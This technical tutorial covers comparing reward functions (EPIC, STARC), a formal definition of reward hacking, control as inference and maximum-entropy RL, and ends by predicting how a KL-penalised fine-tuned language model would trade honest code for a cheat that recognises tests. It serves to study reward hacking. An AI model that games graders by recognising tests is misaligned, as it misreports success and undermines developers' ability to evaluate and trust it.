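4. Adjust the potentials by gradient descent to reduce the cost, then plot the result.

In the chain, the shaped rewards for the three possible steps were 5, −4 and −5, and their absolute values add up to 14. Suppose the search can vary only the potential of the middle state. Lowering it by 5 changes the rewards to 0, 1 and 0, which brings the total to its minimum of 1. This recovers the original function and makes it clear that only finishing is rewarded.

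Jenner and Gleave first tried this on 10-by-10 grids, where they could plot the reward for every possible move. One reward gave 1 point at a goal square in the corner and nothing elsewhere. They disguised it with shaping based on the distance to the goal, the reverse of that shaping, or random potentials. The method recovered something close to the simple original each time. It also recovered a reward for following a particular path, even though that reward was nonzero in more places.

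Preprocessing did less to clarify rewards learned from simulated data. Jenner and Gleave trained one model on comparisons of behaviour and another on expert demonstrations. On the grid, the model trained on comparisons stayed noisy after preprocessing, with the goal only somewhat easier to see, and the one trained on demonstrations was further still from the true reward. Shaping can't remove the noise, so the models had learned something other than the true reward with shaping added.

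The method helped more in mountain car, a standard control task, where Jenner and Gleave plotted learned rewards over time as an expert drove. The improvement was largest when the simulated judges had used a shaped reward, which was meant to imitate people who give credit for partial progress. Some noise remained there too, but the same procedure produced clean curves from shaped versions of the true reward, so the noise probably reflects real errors in the model.

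The plots are the evidence for readability, and readers have to judge them by eye. Jenner and Gleave also warn that shaping affects how easily an agent learns, so an agent trained on the original reward may behave differently from one trained on the readable version.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Most pairs of rewards are neither equivalent nor opposite, so we need a way to measure how different they are. Subtracting one from the other is a poor way to do this. Doubling every value in a reward can produce a large difference without changing behaviour at all. The difference between a reward with tiny values and its negative is small, even though they rank all policies in reverse order.

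Better measures work in three steps. Suppose an agent chooses once between three actions, whose rewards are (1, 0, 0) under one function and (1, 0.9, 0) under the other.

1. **Remove shaping.** When there is only one choice to make, shaping can only add the same constant to all three rewards, so subtracting the average removes it. The rewards become (0.67, −0.33, −0.33) and (0.37, 0.27, −0.63).
2. **Normalise.** Divide each set by its length, the square root of the sum of its squares. The lengths are 0.82 and 0.78, and the results are (0.82, −0.41, −0.41) and (0.47, 0.34, −0.81).
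3. **Measure.** The straight-line distance between these two points is 0.92. Halving it gives a scale on which exact opposites are 1 apart, and the distance is 0.46.

On the same scale, (10, 7, 7) is at distance 0 from (1, 0, 0), because it is (1, 0, 0) multiplied by 3 with 7 added to each reward. The rewards (1, 0.1, 0) are at a distance of about 0.05 from (1, 0, 0).

The distance of 0.46 reflects how differently the two functions score the second action, even though they have the same best action. A training run that settles on the second action loses a tenth of the available reward under one function and all of it under the other.

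#### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues introduced a distance of this kind called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It requires no training and no knowledge of how the environment responds to actions. To remove shaping, EPIC first computes $m(s)$, the average reward for leaving state $s$ with a random action and a random next state, and $\bar{m}$, the average of $m$ over random states. It then replaces the reward with

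$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar{m}$$

If shaping has raised the potential of $s'$, the reward for arriving there is higher and the average reward for leaving it is lower by a matching amount, so the two changes cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen sample of transitions and reports the distance $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. This step both normalises the rewards and measures how far apart they are.

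EPIC can detect differences between rewards that you would miss by watching a trained agent. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards on a small grid, one of which had a steep penalty for falling off a "cliff". The two have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27. The difference affects behaviour once the agent can slip, because the optimal policy for the cliff reward then incurs a small penalty to walk further from the edge.

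They also proved a bound. The regret from optimising reward B when A is the true one is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B)$$

The norm $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures how large the values of $R_A$ are. The constant $K$ is large if the optimal policies often make transitions that the sample rarely contains. The bound applies to any environment, including untested ones.

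In a maze experiment, a learned reward's distance from the true reward predicted how well agents trained on it scored. Two learned rewards had distances of 0.04 and 0.07, measured on the movements of a random policy, and agents trained on them scored about −5.5, close to the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward. Two others had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their agents scored −27 and −31. The pattern held in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

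The method's result can depend heavily on which movements are sampled. Gleave and colleagues built a reward to defeat the method by matching the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it gave more reward than the goal did. Its distance from the true reward was 0.02 on random movements and almost zero on an expert's, but agents trained on it scored −30. The distance rose to 0.40 only on a mixture of random and expert movements, which got round the wall and then strayed.

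A broader sample of transitions can also cause errors. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates a learned reward on transitions unlike any in the reward's training data, where its values are inaccurate. The paper proposes a distance called DARD, which uses knowledge of the environment's transitions.

#### What EPIC's bound leaves open

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues accept EPIC's bound on how much reward an agent can lose, but argue that the loss should be compared with the gap in reward between the best and worst policies. EPIC compares it with the size of the numbers in the reward function, and those can be huge even when all policies earn nearly the same reward.

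Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, and then a green or a red light comes on with equal probability, regardless of the button. Two reward functions both give 100 for green and −100 for red. One also adds 1 for the left button and subtracts 1 for the right, and the other does the reverse. Their optimal policies are opposite, and an agent that follows the wrong one loses 2 points, which is all that its choice could affect. But the lights account for almost all the variation in reward, so if all states and actions have equal weight, the two functions have a correlation of 0.9998 and an EPIC distance of only 0.01. The loss is small beside rewards of about 100, and EPIC's bound holds.

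The proof in *STARC* generalises this trick. It takes two opposite rewards, shrinks both, and adds to each a large term that doesn't affect behaviour in that environment. The EPIC distance between them can then come arbitrarily close to zero while the relative regret stays at its maximum. The EPIC distance can also be positive for two rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment, so a large distance doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

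#### What STARC guarantees

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that remove S'-redistribution as well as shaping. The simplest version replaces the reward with

$$\mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\right]$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. The average runs over the results that the action really has in the environment. For the buttons, the lights average out, leaving (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which are at the maximum distance of 1. In the choice between three actions, $V^\pi$ for a random policy is the average reward, which is why subtracting the average was the right first step.

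A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards give the same policy order. For other pairs, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove bounds in both directions. Let $R_1$ be the true reward and $R_2$ the one that somebody optimises, and consider every change from one policy to another that scores at least as well under $R_2$. The worst loss is the largest drop in true return that any such change causes, and the range is the gap between the best and worst true returns. As long as the range isn't zero,

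$$L\,d(R_1,R_2) \;\le\; \frac{\text{worst loss}}{\text{range}} \;\le\; U\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

for some positive constants $L$ and $U$. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss, and a large distance guarantees that some change of policy would be costly. The bounds cover partial optimisation as well as optimal policies.

Suppose the true reward for three actions is (1, 0, 0) and the reward being optimised is (1, 0.9, 0). An agent that picks the first action 90% of the time and the third 10% of the time scores 0.9 under both. If it switches to always picking the second action, it still scores 0.9 under the reward being optimised, but its true return falls to 0. For this pair of rewards, that loss of 0.9, out of a range of 1, is the largest possible without lowering the score being optimised.

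The constants depend on the environment and the version of the distance, and the theorem doesn't give their values, so converting a distance of 0.46 into a regret takes further work. In 49,152 comparisons of rewards in random environments with 32 states, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD, and moderately better, at 0.86, for the STARC distance that normalises and measures in the same way.

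In large environments, the distances have to be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be far off. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm, measuring distance on a scale from 0 to 2. They estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it at 0.90, when the correct distance is 0. The estimates still came out in the expected order, with the opposite reward furthest away at 1.71, so they could be used to rank candidate rewards but not to decide whether one is close enough to the true reward.

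STARC also gives up EPIC's independence from the environment. The STARC paper treats this as a minor limitation, since an agent that can train in an environment can also take samples from it. That is reasonable when the environment is available, but if a designer wants to know how a reward will perform in an environment nobody can sample yet, EPIC's weaker guarantee may be the only one available.

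### When a proxy is safe to optimise

A designer might settle for less than equivalence and ask only that raising the proxy reward never lowers the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this into a definition. Two reward functions are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

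$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Otherwise they are unhackable. Ties don't count as disagreement, so an unhackable proxy may ignore some distinctions.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the robot's only choice is which set of rooms to clean, a proxy that gives 1 point for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that gives points only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Ignoring the relative importance of rooms can also make a proxy hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above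 the kitchen alone.

The proxies in this example are safe because the robot never acts at random. Suppose instead that the robot may clean the attic on a random half of all days and otherwise do nothing. This policy scores 0.5 under both the true reward and the proxy that ignores the kitchen. Cleaning only the kitchen every day scores 1 under the true reward and 0 under that proxy. Switching from the kitchen policy to the random one therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so the proxy is now hackable.

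Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. A proxy that leaves out part of what matters but still ranks some policies above others will therefore disagree with the true reward about some policies.

The reason is easiest to see if an agent may pick one policy at random at the start and keep it. Two unhackable rewards must share a best and a worst policy, apart from ties, and mixtures of those two policies produce every return in between. Suppose some other policy has the same return as a mixture with 60% of the best policy under one reward, but only 40% under the other. A half-and-half mixture is then worse than that policy under the first reward and better under the second, so the pair is hackable. An unhackable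 pair must therefore place every policy at the same point between worst and best, which means both rewards rank all policies identically. The proof is longer for policies that must make a new choice in each state, but the result is the same.

Restricting the set of policies doesn't necessarily make a proxy unhackable. The theorem still holds if the set contains only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones. It applies whenever the set includes every small variation on at least one of its policies. By the same reasoning, a KL penalty that holds a policy near its reference model can't make a proxy unhackable, although it can limit the damage. For a finite set, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists. But a designer can still easily choose a hackable one, as the attic example shows.

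Skalse, Howe and colleagues say the definition may be too strict. It counts a disagreement of any size over any two policies, however unlikely training is to find them. It also counts harmless policies that score badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward, such as that of a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. They suggest ignoring small losses or weighting policies by how likely training is to reach them.

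They sensibly recommend using learned rewards to produce a policy, which developers should then validate before deployment. But their claim that such rewards can't be safely optimised because they are almost certainly hackable goes further than the theorem. By the definition, (1, 0.1, 0) is a hackable proxy for (1, 0, 0), yet a change of policy that doesn't lower the proxy return can lower the true return by at most a tenth of its range.

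## Treating reward as evidence: control as inference

In control as inference, we suppose that things went well and use Bayes' rule to work out what the agent probably did. This turns differences in return into probabilities.

Researchers came to the idea by different routes. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov looked for control problems that are easy to solve. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) showed that solving such problems is equivalent to computing a probability distribution. Brian Ziebart used related mathematics for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. Levine's 2018 tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, brought this work together in a version that starts from a yes-or-no variable.

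### The optimality variable

At each step $t$, Levine adds a variable $O_t$, which is 1 if the step was "optimal" and 0 if it wasn't. Its probability depends on the reward:

$$P(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) \propto \exp\left(\frac{r(s_t,a_t)}{\alpha}\right)$$

The temperature $\alpha$ determines how much differences in reward affect probability. We then condition on every $O_t$ being 1 and infer which actions the agent probably took.

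Conditioning works like a filter. Suppose 3,000 copies of the office robot from the first section choose a plan at random. A thousand mop by the desk (return 4), a thousand walk carefully to the kitchen (7.29) and a thousand take the shortcut that breaks the vase (8.1). If we treat each plan as a single choice and set the temperature to 1, the filter keeps each robot with probability $\exp(\text{return} - 8.1)$. Subtracting the highest return stops any probability from exceeding 1 and doesn't change the proportions of plans among the robots kept.

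The filter keeps all 1,000 robots that took the shortcut, 445 of those that took the careful route and 17 of those that took the desk job. Of the robots that remain, 68% took the shortcut, 30% the careful route and 1% the desk job, and these percentages are the soft-optimal policy.

The name "optimality variable" is misleading, because the variable is a rule for turning returns into choice probabilities. The careful route's 30% can't be the probability that the route is optimal, since it is certainly not optimal under this reward.

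The result also depends on how the robots chose before the filter, which is the prior. If nine robots in ten had started on the careful route and the rest on the shortcut, 80% of those remaining would be careful. Levine assumes a uniform prior and points out that any other prior can go into the reward instead, by adding $\alpha \log p(a \mid s)$ to the reward for each action. (For a fine-tuned language model, the reference model plays the part of the prior.)

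For a whole path $\tau$ of states and actions, the probabilities multiply, so the rewards in the exponent add up:

$$P(\tau \mid O_{1:T}=1) \propto \left[p(s_1)\prod_{t} p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\right]\exp\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

The term in square brackets is the probability that the environment responds as the path requires. In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, it is 1 for possible paths and 0 for impossible ones. The probability of a possible path is therefore proportional to $\exp(\text{return}/\alpha)$, so the possible path with the highest return is the most probable.

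An optimal policy needs to include only one of several equally good plans, but this distribution includes them all. Kappen and colleagues illustrate this with four blocks stacked at one position on a ring of four. The task is to rebuild the stack at the opposite position, moving one block at a time to a neighbouring position. Going left is as good as going right, and the solution gives each direction equal probability for the first move.

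### Working backwards from the last step

Listing every path soon becomes impossible, so the calculation runs backwards from the end of the episode. Let $b_t(s,a)$ be the probability, up to a constant, that every step from $t$ onwards is "optimal" if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Levine calls these quantities backward messages. At the last step, the message is $\exp(r/\alpha)$. At earlier steps,

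$$b_t(s,a) = \exp\left(\frac{r(s,a)}{\alpha}\right)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,b_{t+1}(s') \qquad b_t(s)=\sum_a b_t(s,a)$$

and the policy is $\pi(a\mid s) = b_t(s,a)/b_t(s)$.

For example, a robot in a corridor can enter the room on the left or the one on the right, and then has time for one of three jobs there. The jobs on the left are worth 2, 0 and 0. The jobs on the right are worth 1.5 each. With a temperature of 1:

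1. The message for the left room is $e^2 + e^0 + e^0 = 9.39$.
2. The message for the right room is $3e^{1.5} = 13.45$.
3. The robot goes right with probability $13.45/(9.39+13.45)$, or 59%.

The optimal policy is to go left and take the job worth 2. That is also the most probable single plan, at 32%, but the three plans on the right have a probability of 20% each, so the soft-optimal robot goes right about 60% of the time.

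The same calculation is easier to compare with ordinary planning after taking logarithms. Write $Q(s,a) = \alpha\log b_t(s,a)$ for the value of an action and $V(s) = \alpha\log b_t(s)$ for the value of a state. In a deterministic environment,

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s') \qquad V(s) = \alpha\log\sum_a \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\alpha}\right)$$

These are the soft Bellman equations. The ordinary Bellman equation, the standard tool for computing optimal policies, has the same first part but sets $V(s)$ to the largest $Q(s,a)$. The log-sum-exp is a "soft" maximum that is higher when several options are good. The two rooms have ordinary values of 2 and 1.5, and soft values of 2.24 and 2.60.

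The extra value is a bonus for randomness, which researchers measure by entropy:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log\pi(a \mid s)$$

Entropy is 0 if the agent always picks the same action and $\log 3$, about 1.10, if it picks each of three actions with equal probability. In the right-hand room, the robot earns 1.5 whatever it does and chooses each job with equal probability, so the soft value is $1.5 + 1.10 = 2.60$. Levine shows that, in deterministic environments, conditioning on "optimality" gives the policy that maximises expected return plus $\alpha$ times the entropy at each step.

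### Why the size of the reward matters

Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the optimal policy or the policy order, but it does change the soft-optimal policy. At a temperature of 1, a soft-optimal agent choosing between actions worth 1 and 0.9 picks the better one with probability $\sigma(0.1)$, or 52%. That probability rises to 73% if the rewards are 10 and 9, and to more than 99.99% if they are 100 and 90.

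The formula depends only on the ratio of reward to temperature, so dividing the temperature by ten has the same effect as multiplying every reward by ten. As the temperature approaches zero, the policy approaches the ordinary optimal one. At a temperature of 0.1, the robot in the corridor already goes left 98% of the time.

Without a temperature, a reward function doesn't determine any probabilities. We can't infer the temperature from behaviour alone, because an agent with large rewards and a high temperature can act just like one with small rewards and a low temperature. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) therefore sets the temperature to 1 by convention and measures rewards in the resulting units.

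Potential shaping remains harmless in a deterministic task without discounting, because the constant it adds to every return cancels when the probabilities are normalised.

### Luck treated as a choice

Conditioning gives bad results when chance affects the outcome. Suppose a robot can take a safe action that gives a reward of 1 or a gamble that gives +3 or −3 with equal probability. The gamble's expected reward is 0, so the safe action is better.

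In an example with 1,000 robots, half of them gamble and the temperature is 1. We subtract 3 from every reward so that the filter keeps every robot that wins.

- Of the 500 safe robots, the filter keeps $500e^{-2}$, or about 68.
- Of the 250 that gamble and win, it keeps all 250.
- Of the 250 that gamble and lose, it keeps $250e^{-6}$, which is less than 1.

About 79% of the remaining robots gambled, so exact conditioning recommends gambling 79% of the time. The formula gives the same answer:

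$$\frac{\tfrac12 e^{3}+\tfrac12 e^{-3}}{e^{1}+\tfrac12 e^{3}+\tfrac12 e^{-3}} = \frac{10.07}{12.79} = 0.79$$

Among the gamblers that pass the filter, 99.75% won. The filter selects for luck as well as good decisions, and the resulting policy is computed as if the robot could choose both. A robot that follows this policy wins only half its gambles and earns 0.21 on average, less than the 0.5 it would earn by picking an action at random.

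If the gamble instead pays +10 once in a hundred times and −100 otherwise, its expected reward is −98.9. The policy produced by exact conditioning still chooses it over the safe action 99% of the time. Levine describes such a policy as risk-seeking, because a very good outcome dominates the calculation even if disaster is far more likely.

This treatment of chance is correct in Todorov's original problem, because his controller changes the probabilities of the next state directly instead of picking from a list of actions. It can change them in any way that keeps impossible transitions impossible, and it incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the original ones.

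Such a controller would shift the odds of the +3 or −3 coin toss from 50:50 to 99.75:0.25. Its average reward would then be 2.99, and subtracting a penalty of 0.68 for the shift leaves 2.31. Exact conditioning gives the gamble the same value, $\log 10.07 = 2.31$. That value is right for a controller that can bias the coin under that penalty, but a robot usually can't.

The error also makes exact conditioning give different results for equivalent rewards. Replacing the +3 and −3 with a guaranteed 0 is an S'-redistribution, which preserves the ranking of policies, but it reduces how often exact conditioning picks the action from 79% to 27%.

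### Holding the environment fixed

The repair is to let conditioning change the agent's choices but not the environment's probabilities. Levine gets this from variational inference, a standard technique for approximating a complicated distribution with the closest member of a simpler family. Here the family consists of all the path distributions that some policy could produce in the real environment:

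$$q(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_t p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The policy $\pi$ is free, and everything else is fixed at its true value. Closeness is measured by the KL divergence from $q$ to the exact posterior. The environment's probabilities appear in both distributions and cancel, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

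This is the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The soft Bellman equation for actions becomes

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V(s')\right]$$

with a factor of $\gamma$ before the expectation if there is discounting. The next state's value now enters as a plain average, whereas exact conditioning uses $\alpha\log\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\exp(V(s')/\alpha)\right]$. The maximum over the agent's own actions stays soft.

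In the example, the gamble's value becomes the average of +3 and −3, which is 0. The robot therefore gambles with probability $e^0/(e^0+e^1)$, or 27%. Its expected reward is 0.73 and its entropy is 0.58, for a total of 1.31. The policy that gambles 79% of the time scores 0.73 on the same objective.

| Temperature | Gambles under exact conditioning | Gambles with the environment fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
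| 10 | 49% | 48% |
| 1 | 79% | 27% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.99% | Under 0.01% |

Lowering the temperature helps only the repaired version. Under exact conditioning, it makes the policy more likely to choose the wrong action, because the largest possible payoff dominates even more.

Ziebart had made the same correction in inverse reinforcement learning in 2010. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that he replaced the entropy of whole paths with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices and requires each choice to be independent of future states. This removes the bonus an agent would otherwise get for heading towards places where the environment is unpredictable. The equations in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) have the same form as the repaired ones above, with a soft maximum over actions and an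 ordinary average over next states.

The repaired policy is the closest a real agent can come to the posterior of the original probability model. Anyone who uses control as inference to predict behaviour should check whether a formula gives the policy or the posterior, since the two differ whenever chance affects the outcome.

### Agents that don't know their environment

These calculations assume that the environment's probabilities are known, but an agent in training has to discover them. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) object that the common formulation ignores this uncertainty because it replaces each unknown reward with the agent's current average estimate.

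In one example, an agent chooses repeatedly among several actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent initially assigns equal probability to each possibility. Every other action gives slightly less than 1, say 0.999.

The agent should try action 2 once. If the reward is 2, the agent keeps choosing action 2 and has lost nothing. If the reward is −2, it switches to action 1, having lost 3 compared with choosing action 1 from the start. The average loss is 1.5, the lowest possible if there are enough rounds to make the trial worthwhile.

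A soft-optimal agent values action 2 at 0, the average of 2 and −2. With ten actions, it chooses action 2 about 4% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about once in 196,000 tries at a temperature of 0.1. If action 2's true reward is 2, a forecaster who applies the formula to the true rewards at the lower temperature would expect the agent to choose it 99.96% of the time.

O'Donoghue and colleagues compared how much total reward different methods lose while learning in this problem. Thompson sampling, which draws one possible environment at random from the agent's beliefs and acts optimally for it, loses 2 on average. Soft Q-learning, an algorithm based on the soft Bellman equations, loses an amount that grows at least in proportion to the number of actions.

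Their proposed correction, K-learning, loses at most 2.2. It applies the exponential to each possible value of an action and averages afterwards, so that the unknown action is worth

$$\alpha\log\left(\tfrac12 e^{2/\alpha}+\tfrac12 e^{-2/\alpha}\right)$$

At a temperature of 0.1, this is 1.93 instead of 0, and with ten actions the agent picks action 2 on its first try 99.9% of the time. In larger problems, K-learning adds a bonus to the estimated reward for actions the agent has rarely tried, and it adjusts the temperature during learning.

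The formula has the same form as the one that overvalued the coin toss. Optimism is a mistake there because winning one toss doesn't make the next more likely to win. But when the agent can learn a payoff, as with action 2, optimism leads it to try the action and find out. Action 2's payoff never changes, so the agent can stop after one bad result or repeat a good one indefinitely.

The second experiment, DeepSea, uses a square grid with $N$ rows. The agent starts at the top left, moves left or right at every step and drops one row each time. Each move right incurs a small penalty, and the only positive reward is at the bottom right, so the agent must go right every time to reach it. An agent choosing at random succeeds about once in $2^N$ episodes, or once in a million for $N = 20$. The learning time of soft Q-learning rose steeply with grid size, while K-learning and Thompson sampling handled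 large grids. The results were similar with small neural networks in place of tables of values.

On a broader set of benchmark tasks, soft Q-learning did markedly worse on those that require exploration. It also did worse on some basic tasks, but O'Donoghue and colleagues attribute that to its temperature, which they had tuned for DeepSea and was too high for tasks with many actions. They tested only small problems and leave larger ones to future work. They also acknowledge that soft methods can perform extremely well where exploration isn't the main difficulty. The objection therefore applies mainly to agents that are still learning, or that stopped learning before they found the best behaviour. If the agent already knows its environment, the repaired equations still hold.

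### An algorithm, a model of people and a forecast

Researchers use the same formula for three purposes, and success in one is weak evidence for another.

When control as inference is used to design algorithms, it only has to produce policies that work. Todorov's version turns the Bellman equation into a linear one, which standard numerical methods solve quickly. He built a learning algorithm, Z-learning, on this equation and compared it with Q-learning on grid worlds, using the same random exploration for both. The two learned equally fast on a small grid, and Z-learning was clearly faster on a larger one.

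Kappen and colleagues used the framework to borrow approximation methods from statistics. Exact inference for stacking four blocks on six positions over 11 steps would have needed about 15 gigabytes of memory. One of the approximate methods found a correct plan in every instance they ran, but took more computing time. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) adds that algorithms derived from the framework often outperform versions without the randomness. None of these results depends on a real agent choosing in proportion to exponentiated returns when left to itself.

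Economists reached the same equations by assuming that a person always picks the option with the highest total value. That total is the sum of a part an analyst can model and a private part, or shock, that the analyst can't see. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the person's choices look random to the analyst, with soft-optimal probabilities. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the action values and choice probabilities are exactly those of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

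A commuter who takes the slower of two trains 27% of the time could be choosing partly at random, or could always be choosing the better train for reasons the analyst can't see, such as a free seat. The formula fits both explanations. Anyone who wants to help the commuter needs to know which is right, because taking the slower train is a mistake only in the first case.

The assumption of independent shocks is also doubtful for similar options. Suppose two equally good train lines each get half the passengers. If the operator paints half of one line's red trains blue and an analyst counts red and blue trains as separate options, the formula gives each of the three options a third. The repainted line's predicted share rises to two thirds, although nothing passengers care about has changed.

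Neuroscientists have used a related model for planning in the brain. In *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, simulated agents used the model to choose paths through a seven-level decision tree, and their total costs were close to the lowest possible. This makes the model a workable way to plan, but evidence that people or animals plan this way has to come from their behaviour and brain activity.

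Forecasting a trained agent's behaviour requires the most assumptions. Training must have optimised expected return plus an entropy bonus and come close to the maximum. The forecaster must also know the temperature, the prior and the environment in which the agent will act. There is no particular reason to expect these probabilities from an agent trained without the entropy bonus, or from one that learned to pursue something other than its reward. In the sphere-visiting experiment, the agent followed the anti-expert into ever more negative reward, which a soft-optimal policy at a low temperature would not have done.

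Levine's derivation shows which policy is best for the maximum-entropy objective, but not whether a given training run found it. The forecaster can test that on the agent itself:

1. Choose several pairs of options whose expected returns are known.
2. Record how often the agent picks the better one in each pair.
3. Take the logarithm of the odds and plot it against the difference in return.

If the formula holds with a uniform prior, the points lie on a straight line through zero with slope $1/\alpha$. An agent that picks the better option 73% of the time when that option's return is higher by 1 has a temperature of 1, and should pick it 88% of the time when the difference is 2. If it instead picks that option 99% of the time, either the formula is wrong for this agent or the calculated returns are wrong.

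### Why the exponential form is an assumption

Making the probability of "optimality" an exponential function of reward is a choice that Bayes' rule doesn't require. Levine admits that it may look peculiar and arbitrary, but defends it by the convenient results it leads to. Other choices are in use. Millidge and colleagues point out that the cross-entropy method, a common planning algorithm, fits the same framework with a threshold in place of the exponential, so that a path counts as "optimal" only if its return exceeds a set level.

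For the three office plans, a threshold of 7 gives the shortcut and the careful route 50% each and the desk job 0%. A threshold of 8 gives the shortcut 100%. For the same returns, the exponential with a temperature of 1 gave the shortcut 68%, the careful route 30% and the desk job 1%.

The KL divergence is also a choice. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) extended the theory to the family of Rényi divergences, which includes the KL divergence.

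In the economists' version, the exponential form comes from the distribution of the shocks. *Extreme Q-Learning* (2023) cites Daniel McFadden's 1972 proof that independent, identically distributed shocks produce these choice probabilities only if they follow a Gumbel distribution. Anyone who uses the formula to model people with private shocks is therefore assuming a Gumbel distribution.

The choice of shock distribution matters most for rare behaviour. With Gumbel shocks and a temperature of 1, an agent choosing between two options picks the better one 73% of the time when that option leads by 1. When it leads by 5, the agent picks the worse one 0.7% of the time. Normally distributed shocks, scaled to give the same 73%, reduce that error rate to 0.1%. Observations of close decisions can hardly distinguish the two models, but their predicted error rates at a lead of 5 differ by a factor of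 more than six.

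## Predicting a fine-tuned language model from its reward and its starting model

When developers fine-tune a language model with a KL penalty, the exponential formula linking reward to probability follows from the objective they chose, whereas it is an assumption when applied to people. Anyone who knows the reward, the reference model and the strength of the penalty, $\beta$, can calculate how likely each response would be if training succeeded completely.

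### The optimum of reward minus a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let the objective $J(\pi)$ be the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model.

To find the best policy, multiply each response's old probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divide by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right) \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

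Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof, which amounts to three steps:

1. Take logarithms and rearrange, which gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$.
2. Put this into the objective. The reference model's probabilities cancel, leaving $J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$.
3. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

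The proof works only if $Z$ is finite, which it always is if the rewards have an upper limit. The second step also covers models that can't reproduce $\pi^*$ exactly. For them, the best policy they can represent is the one with the smallest KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the reward's evidence for a response, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. This is conditioning on the optimality variable, with the reference model in place of a uniform prior. They argue that this reading separates two ways fine-tuning can go wrong. Developers can aim for the wrong distribution, or training can fail to reach the one they aimed for.

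### Forecasting whether a model will cheat

Suppose a prompt asks for a program. The reference model gives an honest solution with probability 0.2, and with probability 0.001 it gives a program that cheats by recognising the tests. The rest of its answers fail. The grader gives 1 to the honest solution, 2 to the cheat, which passes more tests, and 0 to a failure. At the optimum,

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{cheat})}{\pi^*(\text{honest})} = \frac{0.001}{0.2}\exp\left(\frac{2-1}{\beta}\right)$$

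| $\beta$ | Fails | Honest | Cheats | Cheats per honest answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 79.9% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 63% | 2% | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 57% | 42% | 0.74 |
| 0.189 | 1% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1 |
| 0.1 | Under 0.001% | 0.9% | 99.1% | 110 |

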